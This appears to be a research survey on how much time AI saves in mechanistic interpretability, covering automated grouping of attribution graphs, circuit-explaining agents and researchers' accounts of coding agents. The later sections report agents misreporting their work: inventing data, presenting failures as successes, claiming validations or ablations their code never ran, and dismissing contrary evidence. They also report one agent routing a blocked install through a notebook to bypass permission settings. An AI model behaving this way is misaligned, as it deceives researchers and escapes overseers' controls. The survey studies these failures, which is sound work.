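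## How much work does AI save in grouping attribution graphs?

Even with labels for the features in an attribution graph, a researcher still has to decide which features belong together on the graph's prompt. The usual estimate of one to two hours per graph is for this step, and at least three teams have now automated it. Their groups do about as well as human groups on most of the teams' tests, but none of the tests measures a researcher's time. The hours saved depend on how long she needs to check the groups and how often they are no use to her, and nobody has measured either.

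### Three ways to form groups

In the simplest method, Patel and colleagues have GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each feature from five passages and the words the feature makes more or less likely. The rest of the method uses only these descriptions.

The model next receives the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the most likely next words, and proposes named groups. It then receives the remaining features in batches of 50. It adds each one to an existing group, leaves it ungrouped or, rarely, starts a new group for it. In a final pass, the model merges groups that mean the same thing, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features. Throughout, the model is instructed to keep features that represent a concept separate from features that promote a word, so "Texas" and "say Texas" never merge. The computing cost ranges from $0.05 for heavily pruned graphs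 of 40 to 80 features to $0.60 for graphs of about 585.

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they behave. For each graph, a language model writes four or five test prompts that resemble the original but vary its content. For the Dallas question, one of them is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Software records where each feature is most active in every test prompt and summarizes the results in a few numbers, such as how often that peak falls on the same word.

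Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles, and the first rule that fits decides:

- A feature that peaks on one particular word in at least 80% of the test prompts is a detector for that word.
- A feature that peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", from layer 7 of the model onwards, is a "say" feature. It takes its name from a content word nearby.
- A feature whose activity spreads across the whole prompt stands for a relationship.
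- Most of the others are concept features, which peak on several related words.

Features with the same role and the same name form a group. The test prompts help show what a feature does. For example, one feature is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it could be a detector for that word. On the test prompts it is also active on "the" and "as", and most active on a "the" just before "capital city". Its name under the rules is "Say (capital)". A researcher who disagrees can see which rule produced the name and change it, which is harder when a language model makes the judgement.

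*ADAG* groups the model's own neurons, using data from many prompts at once. It computes two profiles for every neuron on every prompt. One records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and the other records how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the five likeliest answers. To compare two neurons, it measures how similar their input profiles are (*a*) and how similar their output profiles are (*b*), counts negative values as zero, and combines the two:

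similarity = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

This average is low whenever either part is low. Two neurons that respond to the same words (*a* = 0.9) but affect different answers (*b* = 0.1) get 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into groups, and language models write the labels. On questions about state capitals, the method almost never grouped together two neurons that pushed every answer in opposite directions. With k-means, a common alternative, more than 10% of the pairs within groups did this.

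### Comparing the groups with human ones

The most direct comparison uses the 15 hand-annotated graphs mentioned earlier, which come from a software demonstration. Patel and colleagues scored the human groups and their own on two tests. In feature detection, a language model reads a description of a group and has to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to it. In text detection, it has to pick the five passages out of ten that activate the group's features.

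| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| AI, from the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| AI, from the whole graph | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

The human groups are most fairly compared with the AI groups made from the 50 most influential features, because these groups are similar in size. The AI groups score 14 points higher on feature detection and the same on text detection.

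I put more weight on the second result. In feature detection, the judge matches a group's description against the descriptions of single features. The AI formed its groups by putting similar descriptions together, so its groups were well suited to this test. Human annotators also group features by what they connect to or what they do on the prompt, and the descriptions within those groups can be less similar. The judge also never saw the annotators' own names for their groups, because a language model wrote new descriptions for those groups too.

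The jump to 93.4% probably comes from how the nine wrong options are chosen. They come from the features that nobody put in a group. If a person groups five features about Texas and leaves out a sixth, the sixth can turn up as a wrong option that looks right. Once the AI has sorted the whole graph, few such lookalikes are left.

The text detection result was similar with other judges. When Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-5 mini, the human groups scored about one point higher than the AI groups made from the whole graph, which is effectively a tie. However, the sample is only fifteen graphs, and it is effectively smaller because some of the prompts are similar. Three ask which sport Michael Jordan plays, in English, French and Spanish, and another three are analogies that begin with Mexico.

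*ADAG* compares an expert's labels with those of language models for eight groups of neurons that researchers had put together by hand for the Dallas question. The expert and the models worked from the same evidence. Another model then used each label to predict which words drive the group and which answers it promotes. The labels did about equally well on the driving words, with an average correlation of 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the AI. The AI's labels did better on the answers, with 0.81 against 0.65. However, the AI's result is for the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score used in the comparison. An expert who could submit 20 labels and keep the best would presumably also score higher.

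### Finding a step that the researchers expected

A group can be coherent without showing how the model reaches its answer. Patel and colleagues therefore wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and checked whether their method produced a group for the unstated state or country. It did so in 97 cases. In two others, the graph contained a suitable feature that the method had left ungrouped, and in the last, it contained no such feature. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

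This is good evidence that the method finds an intermediate step when there is one with an obvious name. But it overstates the method's performance a little, because the instructions to GPT-5 mini use "say California" as an example of a good group name and recommend keeping groups for neighbouring states. Patel and colleagues seem to have written them with this kind of question in mind. Performance also depends on what the graph is made of. On graphs made of neurons for the same 100 questions, the method could place only 22% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60% of the features in the original graphs. In the neuron graph for Burlington, the group for Vermont disappeared.

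The method did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers along two parallel routes, one that works out the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 additions and had a language model sort the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. Only 12 names described a step in the calculation. Most referred to symbols in the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, or to outputting a number.

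Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection, higher than the human groups had scored on the 15 demonstration graphs. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores show whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the mechanism. That caution must also apply to the 80.8% and 66.6% figures.

### Steering the model with the groups

Birardi and Paulo avoid this problem by testing how the groups affect the model. For the Dallas prompt, their rules put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups: capital, state, Texas, Dallas, Austin, and three "say" groups. They then took a question about a city in another state, suppressed the groups for that state, and amplified the groups from the Dallas graph. The swap succeeded if the model then answered "Austin."

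The automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states, and the groups from the hand-annotated Dallas graph succeeded for 38. A control that the main text calls random succeeded for none. According to the appendix, this control used the human annotator's features with the group names shuffled. Amplifying the 100 most influential features in the graph without any grouping succeeded for 6 states.

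A difference of two states in 49 is well within chance, so the two sets of groups are equally good on this measure. But the human groups needed an average of 4 amplified features per attempt, compared with 96.5 for the automatic groups, and worked at about half the amplification. Someone who wants to understand the graph would surely rather read 4 features than 96. The comparison covers only the amplified groups. The suppressed groups all came from the automatic method, because nobody had annotated the graphs for the other 49 states.

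Without a human comparison, Birardi and Paulo could test many more swaps, including some on other subjects.

| Question about | Swaps tested | Success, best setting for each swap | Success, one fixed setting | Random features, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author who created a character | 90 | 77.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| The capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 31.4% | 0.7% |
| The founder of a product's maker | 132 | 41.7% | 23.5% | 7.6% |
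| The first name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

The groups beat random features on every subject, so they do pick out something real. But the "best setting" column comes from trying seven combinations of groups at several strengths and keeping whichever worked, so it shows only that a working setting exists for many swaps. A researcher who tried the standard setting once would succeed about as often as the next column shows, and would otherwise have to search. The search is automatic and takes little of her time, but she can only run it if she already knows which answer she wants the model to give.

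The painters had the worst results, partly for reasons outside the method. A first name such as "Claude" has many uses besides Monet, and 17% of the nodes in these graphs were error nodes, which the graph software could not resolve into features.

### From equal scores to hours saved

Neither Patel and colleagues nor Birardi and Paulo timed anybody making, reading or correcting groups, in their main texts or their appendices. We therefore can't conclude that the method saves one to two hours per graph, even if its groups are as good as human ones and human ones take that long to make. Birardi and Paulo give only one duration for processing a graph, 14 to 24 minutes, which is time on a single graphics processor. The six hours that *ADAG* took to trace 10,000 additions is also machine time.

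The inference has two gaps. The human groups used as the standard may not have taken one to two hours, since people made them for a demonstration and no one recorded the time. The AI's groups also aren't ready to use as they are. A researcher who groups a graph by hand spends part of that time learning what the graph contains, and she has to learn at least some of that from the AI's groups before she can draw any conclusion from them.

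The table gives a rough estimate of how checking affects the time AI saves if she spends one minute on each grouped feature, comparing its description with the texts that activate it. The one-minute rate is an assumption, and the table leaves out briefing and rework.

| Groups to check | Features | Checking time | Speedup if the work takes 1 hour by hand | Speedup if it takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
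| Patel and colleagues, 50 most influential features | 27 | 27 minutes | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Patel and colleagues, whole graph | 208 | 3.5 hours | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Birardi and Paulo, Dallas graph | 458 | 7.6 hours | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The small grouping saves time even if she checks every member. Fully checking a large grouping takes longer than making a smaller one by hand, so to save time she would have to check only a sample and accept some errors. The large groupings cover more of the graph, so the last two rows don't compare results of equal quality. They show that a method can produce more groups than a person would and still take her longer if she checks them as carefully as she would have worked by hand.

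A person who checks only the grouped features will also miss the ones the AI left out. In the graphs for the capitals questions, the AI left an average of 18 features per graph ungrouped, which would take another 18 minutes to read. In two of the 100 graphs, the feature that mattered was among them.

When the groups are useless, the researcher has to start again by hand. If a check takes *c* minutes, the work by hand takes *h* minutes, and the groups are usable on a share *p* of graphs, she saves time only when *c* is less than *p* × *h*. With 27 minutes of checking, the groups have to be usable on more than 45% of graphs if the work takes an hour by hand, and on more than 22.5% if it takes two. The method probably exceeds that threshold easily for questions like the Dallas one. It almost certainly doesn't for additions, although there she might notice within a minute that the groups only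 name digits, and so lose very little time. Groups that look sensible but miss the mechanism would waste more of her time. I think the main thing one would need to know is how common those are among the graphs that researchers actually want to read, and the published tests lean heavily towards questions with a known intermediate step.

### The steps that remain with people

All three methods require a good deal of manual setup. In *ADAG*, the researchers chose the number of groups by hand, 64 for the capitals questions and 20 for a study of medical advice. Patel and colleagues tuned the instructions to their model. Birardi and Paulo adjusted their thresholds on pilot graphs before fixing them, and a French prompt gave incoherent results until they added a list of French function words. Most of this work is done only once, so it matters little to someone who groups a thousand graphs, but it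 could easily take more time than the method saves for someone who wants to read three.

Other steps recur with every graph. Someone has to choose the prompt, decide how much of the graph to prune, and judge whether the groups answer the original question. To check for an intermediate step, Patel and colleagues searched the group names for the expected state or country. Even this simple text search produced false matches that they had to remove by hand, such as a group named "University" that matched "University of Budapest".

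Someone also has to notice when a label misleads. *ADAG* includes a study of a prompt in which a user in a hurry describes five leftover pills. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, sometimes recommends taking all of them, and 28% of its answers were harmful. When the researchers switched off a group labelled "pills safety redirect", the rate rose to 88%, as the label would suggest, though about a fifth of the answers were incoherent. Switching off another group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", cut the rate to zero, even though that label doesn't suggest a role in harmful answers.

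Someone who trusted that second label would conclude that the model's features for medication reminders were causing the bad advice. But the researchers noticed that the group acts at the last position before the model starts to answer, and thought it was probably responsible for following instructions in general. They couldn't have learned this from the label or the intervention result, and *ADAG* doesn't report how long it took them to work it out.

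### Searching graphs that nobody would have read

Automatic grouping also makes large searches possible. Patel and colleagues searched 1,000 Wikipedia graphs, read ten of them, and found two interesting. Grouping all 1,000 would have cost roughly $50 at their price for heavily pruned graphs. To pick the ten, they had GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, rate every graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria: a hidden intermediate concept, several answers computed in parallel, abstraction beyond the words of the prompt, an unexpected mechanism, and any other interesting structure.

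One of the two interesting graphs was for the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continues with "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers although the prompt never mentions water, and when the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model was planning ahead, but it may just associate "North Fork" with rivers because the phrase usually names one. They don't describe an experiment on the graph that would distinguish the two explanations. The other prompt was about a film that won the Academy Award for Best something, and its graph had separate groups for animation, documentary and other award categories, apparently competing to be the answer.

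Two interesting graphs out of ten is a good result if such graphs are rare, but the researchers didn't read ten random graphs for comparison. The sample is so small that the true rate among graphs the model rates highly could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. If interesting graphs were about as common overall, the ratings would have added nothing.

The search is even less informative about the 990 graphs that nobody read. Reading a random sample of them would help, but the sample would have to be large. If someone read 30 and found nothing interesting, more than 90 of the rest could still be interesting. To be fairly sure that fewer than one in a hundred was interesting, they would have to read about 300 without finding any, and by then the search would no longer save much reading.

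The ratings probably missed some mechanisms. GPT-5.4 received only the names of the groups and a sample of feature descriptions, so it could not see a mechanism that the grouping had failed to capture. If the 1,000 passages had been additions, for example, it would have been rating lists of digits. Its instructions also explained the criteria with examples from Anthropic's published graphs, such as the hidden Texas step in the Dallas question. These examples probably steered it towards kinds of mechanism that researchers already knew about.

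## How much of a whole investigation can an AI agent carry out?

Labelling a feature or grouping the nodes of a graph is one step of an investigation, and a person still decides what to do with the result. An interpretability agent makes that decision itself. Several teams have measured how often agents' explanations are right, but almost nobody has recorded how many hours people spent on these investigations.

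### One component, through a wrong guess and a better one

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent called HyVE that explains the components of a circuit one at a time. In one case they ran it on Meta's Llama 3 8B completing sums of the form "A+B+C=". Other researchers had already found the part of the model that does this arithmetic, which includes an attention head in layer 16.

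HyVE plans what to look at, then writes and runs the code. In one case, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it examined an attention head that attended mostly to the third number at the equals sign, where the model being studied has to give its answer. HyVE guessed that this head was the main carrier of the third number and predicted that switching it off would make the model much less accurate. It ran the experiment and accuracy didn't fall, so it rejected the guess.

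HyVE carries the rejected guess into the next round, where its new guess has to account for the failure. It then proposed that the head was a backup, which matters only when two stronger heads carrying the same number are missing. When it switched off all three, accuracy fell well below its level with only the two stronger heads off. HyVE accepted this explanation, which agrees with Khan and colleagues' own measurements. On 99 sums that the model normally gets right, they found that accuracy was 75% without the strongest of the three heads, 41% without the two strongest, and 12% without all three.

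Backup heads also surprised the people who traced the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, so this is a realistic problem for an agent. HyVE can make up to three guesses per component. If none passes its test, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, and readers need to know this to treat that explanation with suspicion. When several explanations do about equally well, InterpAgent, the feature-labelling agent by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, reports all of them.

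### Six circuits that people had already explained

The agent that Haklay and colleagues built works in much the same way, using Claude Opus 4.1. It can inspect where a head attends, find which next words the head's output favours, and replace that output with the one from a different sentence. They gave it six published circuits, each with 8 to 64 components. Two complete the sentence about Mary and John, in different models. The others pick a year later than a given year, finish an acronym, name the colour of an object, and recall which object is in which box. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component.

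The agent used these calls to test explanations of one of the name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small. It saw that when one person gives another a drink, the head attends to the person who isn't giving it, and wrote down five possible explanations. It then tried sentences with other verbs ("Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to"), sentences with three people, and eventually sentences about companies. It concluded that the head picks out the human recipient of an action and doesn't respond to companies. If the finding about companies holds up, it adds to the published account of the head. But the agent also concluded that the head works out who the recipient is. In the published account, earlier heads do that, and this one only copies the name it attends to. An agent that studies one component at a time can easily make this mistake.

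Haklay and colleagues scored the descriptions by having GPT-5 match each one to the closest published description for that circuit. They call the results competitive with the human analyses, though not consistently equal to them. The test is fairly lenient because each circuit has only two to seven published descriptions. On the year circuit, which has two, guessing would be right half the time. A description can also be closest to the right answer while getting the mechanism partly wrong, as probably happened with the name-copying head.

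The agent's loop added little on this test. When the researchers ran a fixed set of experiments and gave all the output to the same language model to describe in a single pass, it did about as well as the agent. Haklay and colleagues think the scoring misses an advantage of the agent, because it compares only final answers and gives no credit for testing a guess on new sentences. They may be right, but they haven't measured that advantage.

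They also tried a test that needs no human descriptions. Heads in a good group should do the same job, so swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on the five circuits, and random groups scored below −0.17. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, below the published groups on every circuit. The best of its fifteen attempts beat the published groups on three circuits, and a researcher could pick the best attempt automatically. Still, the agent looks further from human work on this test than when a language model matches descriptions.

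### Wrong answer keys and remembered answers

Sometimes the agent disagreed with a published account because the account was doubtful. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases. In the published account of the circuit for objects in boxes, 40 heads fetch the right object. Haklay and colleagues ran three further analyses on all 40, using 500 examples, and found that some of them didn't do this.

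This reflects well on the agent, but it reduces the time saved. When an agent disagrees with an expert, someone has to find out who is right, and here that required new experiments. Nobody recorded how long those experiments took.

Remembered answers are a bigger problem for the scores. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the name circuit, without showing it any experimental results. It named the heads and their jobs almost correctly, but added two wrong heads to the group that detects repetition. GPT-5, the judge, also knew the circuit. During the actual analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader of its explanations would have had little reason to suspect that it already knew the circuit.

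Claude didn't recognise the circuit for objects in boxes, but it needed only one example sentence to guess a mechanism close to the published one. Researchers have explained only a small number of circuits in detail, and the explanations share a few familiar ideas, so a good guess is often close to correct.

To test whether Claude was relying on memory, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of shuffled results into the real experimental results. If Claude were reciting the answer, its scores should have stayed high. They fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, so Claude did use the evidence. Below that level its scores barely changed, which may mean that Claude could still interpret the noisy evidence or that it relied partly on memory.

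When an agent reproduces an answer from memory, it relies on hours of work that other people already did. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how much time it would save on a circuit nobody has studied.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues avoid most of this by using circuits that aren't in the literature. Their benchmark has 84 small models. Each was trained to do a simple job, such as reporting what fraction of the letters so far are "x", with its components following the steps of a short known program. The models have 163 relevant components in total, usually one or two each. HyVE receives the list of components and five examples of inputs and outputs. It must assign each component to one of five categories (a "role tag"), describe what the component does, and say what the whole model does.

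| Language model running HyVE | Role tags correct | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Task descriptions correct | Code that ran without error | Computing cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | run on own hardware |

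The best figures for role tags and task descriptions look impressive, but neither says much about whether the agent understood the mechanism.

Two of the five role tags apply only to attention heads, and the other three apply only to MLPs, the components that process each position in the text separately. HyVE has access to each component's name, which identifies its kind. One tag covers 32 of the 43 attention heads, and another covers 72 of the 120 MLPs. Always choosing the more common tag for each kind, without running any experiments, would therefore be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. The best agent scores 15 points higher than that, and Qwen scores 3 points higher.

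An agent can describe a task correctly from the examples alone. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. In 4 of the 31 cases it never loaded the model, and in 12 it looked at the model's activity without changing anything. Only 15 cases included an experiment that changed something inside the model.

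The quality of the descriptions is therefore the most useful score. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower grade counted. These grades agreed well with those of human raters on a sample. The best average was 0.59, slightly above the score for "partly right". In the model that reports the fraction of "x", one description was right that a head computes a running fraction but wrong that it attends mainly to the "x" positions. The head attends to all earlier positions equally. That mistake would matter little to a researcher who only wanted to know the head's purpose, but it would mislead someone planning to alter the head.

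### Where the agents go wrong

For each of the three commercial models, a rater checked the first guess about 17 components and found that it followed fully from the observations in 16 of them. The agents had more trouble testing these guesses. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but its code failed nearly half the time, often because of mismatched array sizes or misused software functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that ran, but its experiments were more likely to fail to address the guess they were supposed to test.

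A typical weak experiment switches off a component and shows that the model gets worse. This establishes that the component matters but can't distinguish between two theories about what it does. People also find weak experiments hard to spot. Two trained raters agreed closely on whether a description was right, but much less on whether an experiment properly tested a hypothesis (a kappa of 0.83 against 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

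Skipping the tests lowered HyVE's scores surprisingly little. When HyVE accepted its first guess without testing it, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 1 to 14 points, depending on the language model, and description quality fell by at most 0.07. This fits the finding by Haklay and colleagues that a single pass does about as well as a loop. The tests may matter more to people reading the output, who can follow a recorded experiment more easily than they can evaluate a bare claim, but neither team measured this.

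Three people graded each agent's descriptions of ten components in the Llama circuit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the small models, got one right and seven wrong, so success on small models with known answers was a poor guide to which agent would do well on a real one. Gemini tended to describe a component as helping to produce the correct answer if its output pointed towards that answer. The component whose output points most strongly towards the correct answer is an MLP in the last layer, but removing it lowers accuracy by only one point.

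### Newer agents and wider tasks

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in September on a different task. The agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text or reports of clinical symptoms, and has to find the feature among 131,072 that best represents it. It writes test passages, checks which features they activate, compares candidates, and submits one. Its choice is judged against features chosen by human experts.

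The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that are active on the right texts and inactive on similar ones. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for the experts. The agents did much worse at finding features that push the model's writing towards the concept when amplified. On that test, the best agent score was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts.

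Some failures occurred even though the agents had the evidence to avoid them. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a Portuguese feature and wrote the same passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, chose a feature for clinical symptoms although it was strongly active on a medical history that contained no symptoms. In its report, GLM-5.2 dismissed this activity as negligible.

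On another task, Opus 5 tested its hypothesis very carefully. A candidate feature for cats was active on sentences about cats, so Opus 5 also tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", found that the feature responded to the letters "cat", and rejected the candidate. Because the same model did careless work in another investigation, researchers can't decide how closely to check a result based on which model produced it.

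Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, also have agents choose the hypothesis. One agent proposes hypotheses using a database of 13,000 studies, and others run the experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. In one case study, the system searched for the parts of Pythia-1B that distinguish facts from other people's beliefs. Switching off a single attention head cut the model's accuracy at reporting what someone else believes from 86% to 34%, but hardly affected its general ability to predict text. The researchers also had the system reproduce 16 existing papers, and human experts and a language model judged how reliable the reproductions were.

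This is the closest any of these systems comes to carrying out a whole investigation. People still set the objective and the criteria for success, and they can redirect the work at any point. There is no record of how often they did so in the case studies, so it's hard to tell how much of the result came from the agents.

### What people still did

| Study | What people supplied | What people judged | Human time reported |
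|---|---|---|---|
| Haklay and colleagues | Six tasks, the circuits and the tools | Cases where the agent and the published account disagreed | None |
| Khan and colleagues | The circuits, the roles of 163 components and helper code | A sample of HyVE's output and all the Llama descriptions | None |
| Tan and colleagues | Twenty concepts, test texts and expert features | Selected search records and outputs | None |
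| Wang, Fang and colleagues | Objectives, criteria and a library of methods | Reproductions of 16 papers | None in the account of the framework |

An agent study from a neighbouring field does estimate how much time a person spent checking. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes about ten weeks in which an agent designed and trained neural networks for recognising images. About 90% of that time went on training or waiting for computers. During the active phases, a person spent roughly one to two hours a day watching for failures, not counting the recorded interventions. If those phases had filled all seventy days, the total would be 70 to 140 hours. The researchers don't claim that the agent was cheaper than a person, and they have no basis for doing so because nobody did the same project without it.

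### What accuracy can say about hours

Accuracy alone does set a rough limit on the speedup. As with grouped graphs, checking saves time only if the share of results that are right (*p*) exceeds the time to check a component as a fraction of the time to explain it by hand (*f*). If checking catches every error and a researcher redoes the wrong components by hand, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (*f* + 1 − *p*)

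This leaves out briefing and supervising. The table applies it to the Llama circuit, counting partly right descriptions as wrong.

| Language model | Correct | Speedup if checking takes no time | If checking takes a quarter of the time by hand | If checking takes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 of 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

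The figures that assume checking takes no time are approximate upper limits. They would be higher if partly right descriptions were quick to fix, and lower if the agent mostly succeeds on components that a person would also find easy, since those take less time than average. Ten components are also too few to estimate *p* precisely.

The speedup depends as much on *f* as on accuracy. To grade the ten Llama descriptions, Khan and colleagues first had to work out the right answers, because earlier work on the circuit hadn't given each component a role. They switched components off one by one and in combination, and substituted different numbers into the sums, which is most of the work of explaining the circuit by hand. If checking always took this much effort, *f* would be close to 1, and even Sonnet's eight correct descriptions would give a speedup of only 0.83, which is slower than working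 without the agent. In practice, a researcher could read the agent's own experiments and rerun the important ones, which should be much quicker. But she would then depend on the agent to choose experiments that test its claims, which is what the agents did worst.

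## What do researchers say about working with coding agents?

Coding agents such as Claude Code write and run programs on their own, and most interpretability experiments are programs. Researchers can therefore give experiments to a general-purpose agent without building a special system like the ones Haklay, Khan and their colleagues tested. Most who have tried this say their time now goes into checking, but hardly any say how much time they saved overall. Many also have something to gain from how useful agents appear, because they sell interpretability, build tools for agents or sell the agents themselves.

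### Goodfire's experience

Goodfire has published the most detailed account of working with coding agents, but it has reason to present them favourably. It hopes that agents will let it turn computing power into better understanding of models. It also has a commercial interest. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), the notes to an interview with two of its staff, mentions products for developers, deployments at large companies and a $150 million funding round. The failures Goodfire describes are therefore more believable than the successes.

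Scribe, Goodfire's agent, had its best-known success in the loosely worded test on a DNA model, Evo 2. It picked out a feature that is active on stretches of DNA containing the code for ribosomal RNA, a part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already described this feature in the Evo 2 paper. The result is good evidence that an agent can find something real with little guidance, but weak evidence about time saved, because the staff already knew the feature and could presumably confirm it quickly. A feature that nobody had seen before would have taken longer to check.

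Goodfire calls the use of notebooks its biggest lesson. A notebook combines code, results and comments in one document and keeps the program running between steps. An agent that runs scripts may spend several minutes loading a model, hit a trivial error and have to reload everything, whereas in a notebook it can fix and rerun only the faulty step. This mostly saves elapsed time. Notebooks also help reviewers, because they keep each experiment in one labelled file, while agents using scripts left behind near-identical files and stray images.

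Notebooks also gave researchers something new to supervise. When permission settings stopped an agent from installing software, it sometimes found that it could run the same command through the notebook.

The agents' mistakes tended to make results look better than they were, and some are much harder to spot than others:

- **Bugs taken for discoveries.** An agent made an error that produced 100% accuracy and accepted the result. An experienced reader would probably be suspicious as soon as she saw the number.
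- **Failures presented as successes.** An agent called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". (F1 combines how many of the flagged cases are right with how many of the right cases were flagged, and 1 is perfect.) Another way to do this was to emphasise the one input in a hundred that worked. To notice that, the reader has to look at the other 99.
- **Invented data.** An agent that couldn't download a dataset drew a figure showing the trend it expected. The figure could look entirely normal, so the reader may have to go through the code to find out.

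Goodfire doesn't say how often each of these happened, so we can't tell from its account how much checking a typical result needs. It describes some remedies, such as having a second agent criticise the first one's work. In one case GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are from 2025, and Goodfire expected many of these habits to disappear as models improved. But in September 2026, GLM-5.2 still dismissed evidence against its choice of feature in the benchmark described above.

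Goodfire also sees advantages besides speed. Several agents can work on the same question, and Goodfire treats their agreement as a kind of replication. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Agents can also draw on knowledge that a machine learning specialist may lack. Evo 2 behaves differently when it reads TAA, TAG or TGA, and an agent immediately recognises these as the three sequences that signal a cell to stop building a protein. A researcher without a biology background might have to ask a biologist or might miss the pattern.

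### Does an unread result do any harm?

Goodfire uses the term "validation debt" for agent output that piles up faster than people can check it. It calls the debt deep when agents write software too complicated for people to understand. People then have to rely on agents to fix or extend the software, which makes the code even harder to follow. Goodfire considers the debt from experiments shallow because researchers can work on related questions before reading the results.

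This is right for unrelated experiments. A researcher who ignores twenty notebooks on twenty separate questions wastes the compute and misses whatever she might have learned from them, but her other work is no worse.

Goodfire says that researchers often start a batch of parallel follow-ups immediately after a successful first experiment. If the first success came from a bug, all the follow-ups investigate something that doesn't exist. Circuit research is especially vulnerable to this problem because its findings depend on one another. For example, Wang and colleagues had to establish that certain heads in GPT-2 Small copy names before they could ask why those heads attend to "Mary".

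Suppose each result has a 90% chance of being right if the results it builds on are right. Five results on separate questions are each 90% likely to be right. If each result instead builds on the one before, the last has only a 59% chance (0.9^5), even though the agent was equally careful in both cases.

Skipping failed experiments can also lead a researcher to misread a successful one. At the usual 5% significance threshold, twenty experiments on an effect that doesn't exist will produce one positive result on average. A researcher who reads only that result will mistake it for a discovery, because the evidence that it was luck is in the nineteen she skipped.

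Unchecked results do limited harm only as long as no person or other agent acts on them. Goodfire considers agents' lack of long-term memory a crucial limitation and wants them to build up knowledge over the course of a project. An agent with that ability could easily treat last week's unchecked notebook as established fact.

### Three more accounts, with little evidence of time saved

In a talk at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, Chenhao Tan argues that Claude and Gemini can already do interpretability research when told to, and that the bottleneck has moved to reviewing and trusting the agents (Tan 2025, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*). This agrees with Goodfire's account, though the two aren't fully independent, since Tan says his team learned about Goodfire's work when starting the project. He also has a reason to emphasise the problem, because he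 is developing an automatic checker for interpretability agents that is meant to solve it.

In one of his examples, an agent working on a task like the one about Mary and John reported that it had validated its circuit, but its code only checked whether a component was on the list it had been given and never ran the model. Other agents claimed to have switched off parts of the model when their code contained no such step. Someone who reads only the written report can't catch these false claims.

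Tan's MechEvalAgent checks whether a coding agent's code does what the agent planned, whether another agent can reproduce the findings, and whether the findings help predict what happens in new cases. The last is the hardest to check, partly because human reviewers also disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. Tan says his team doesn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself, so researchers can't yet safely use its approval in place of their own review.

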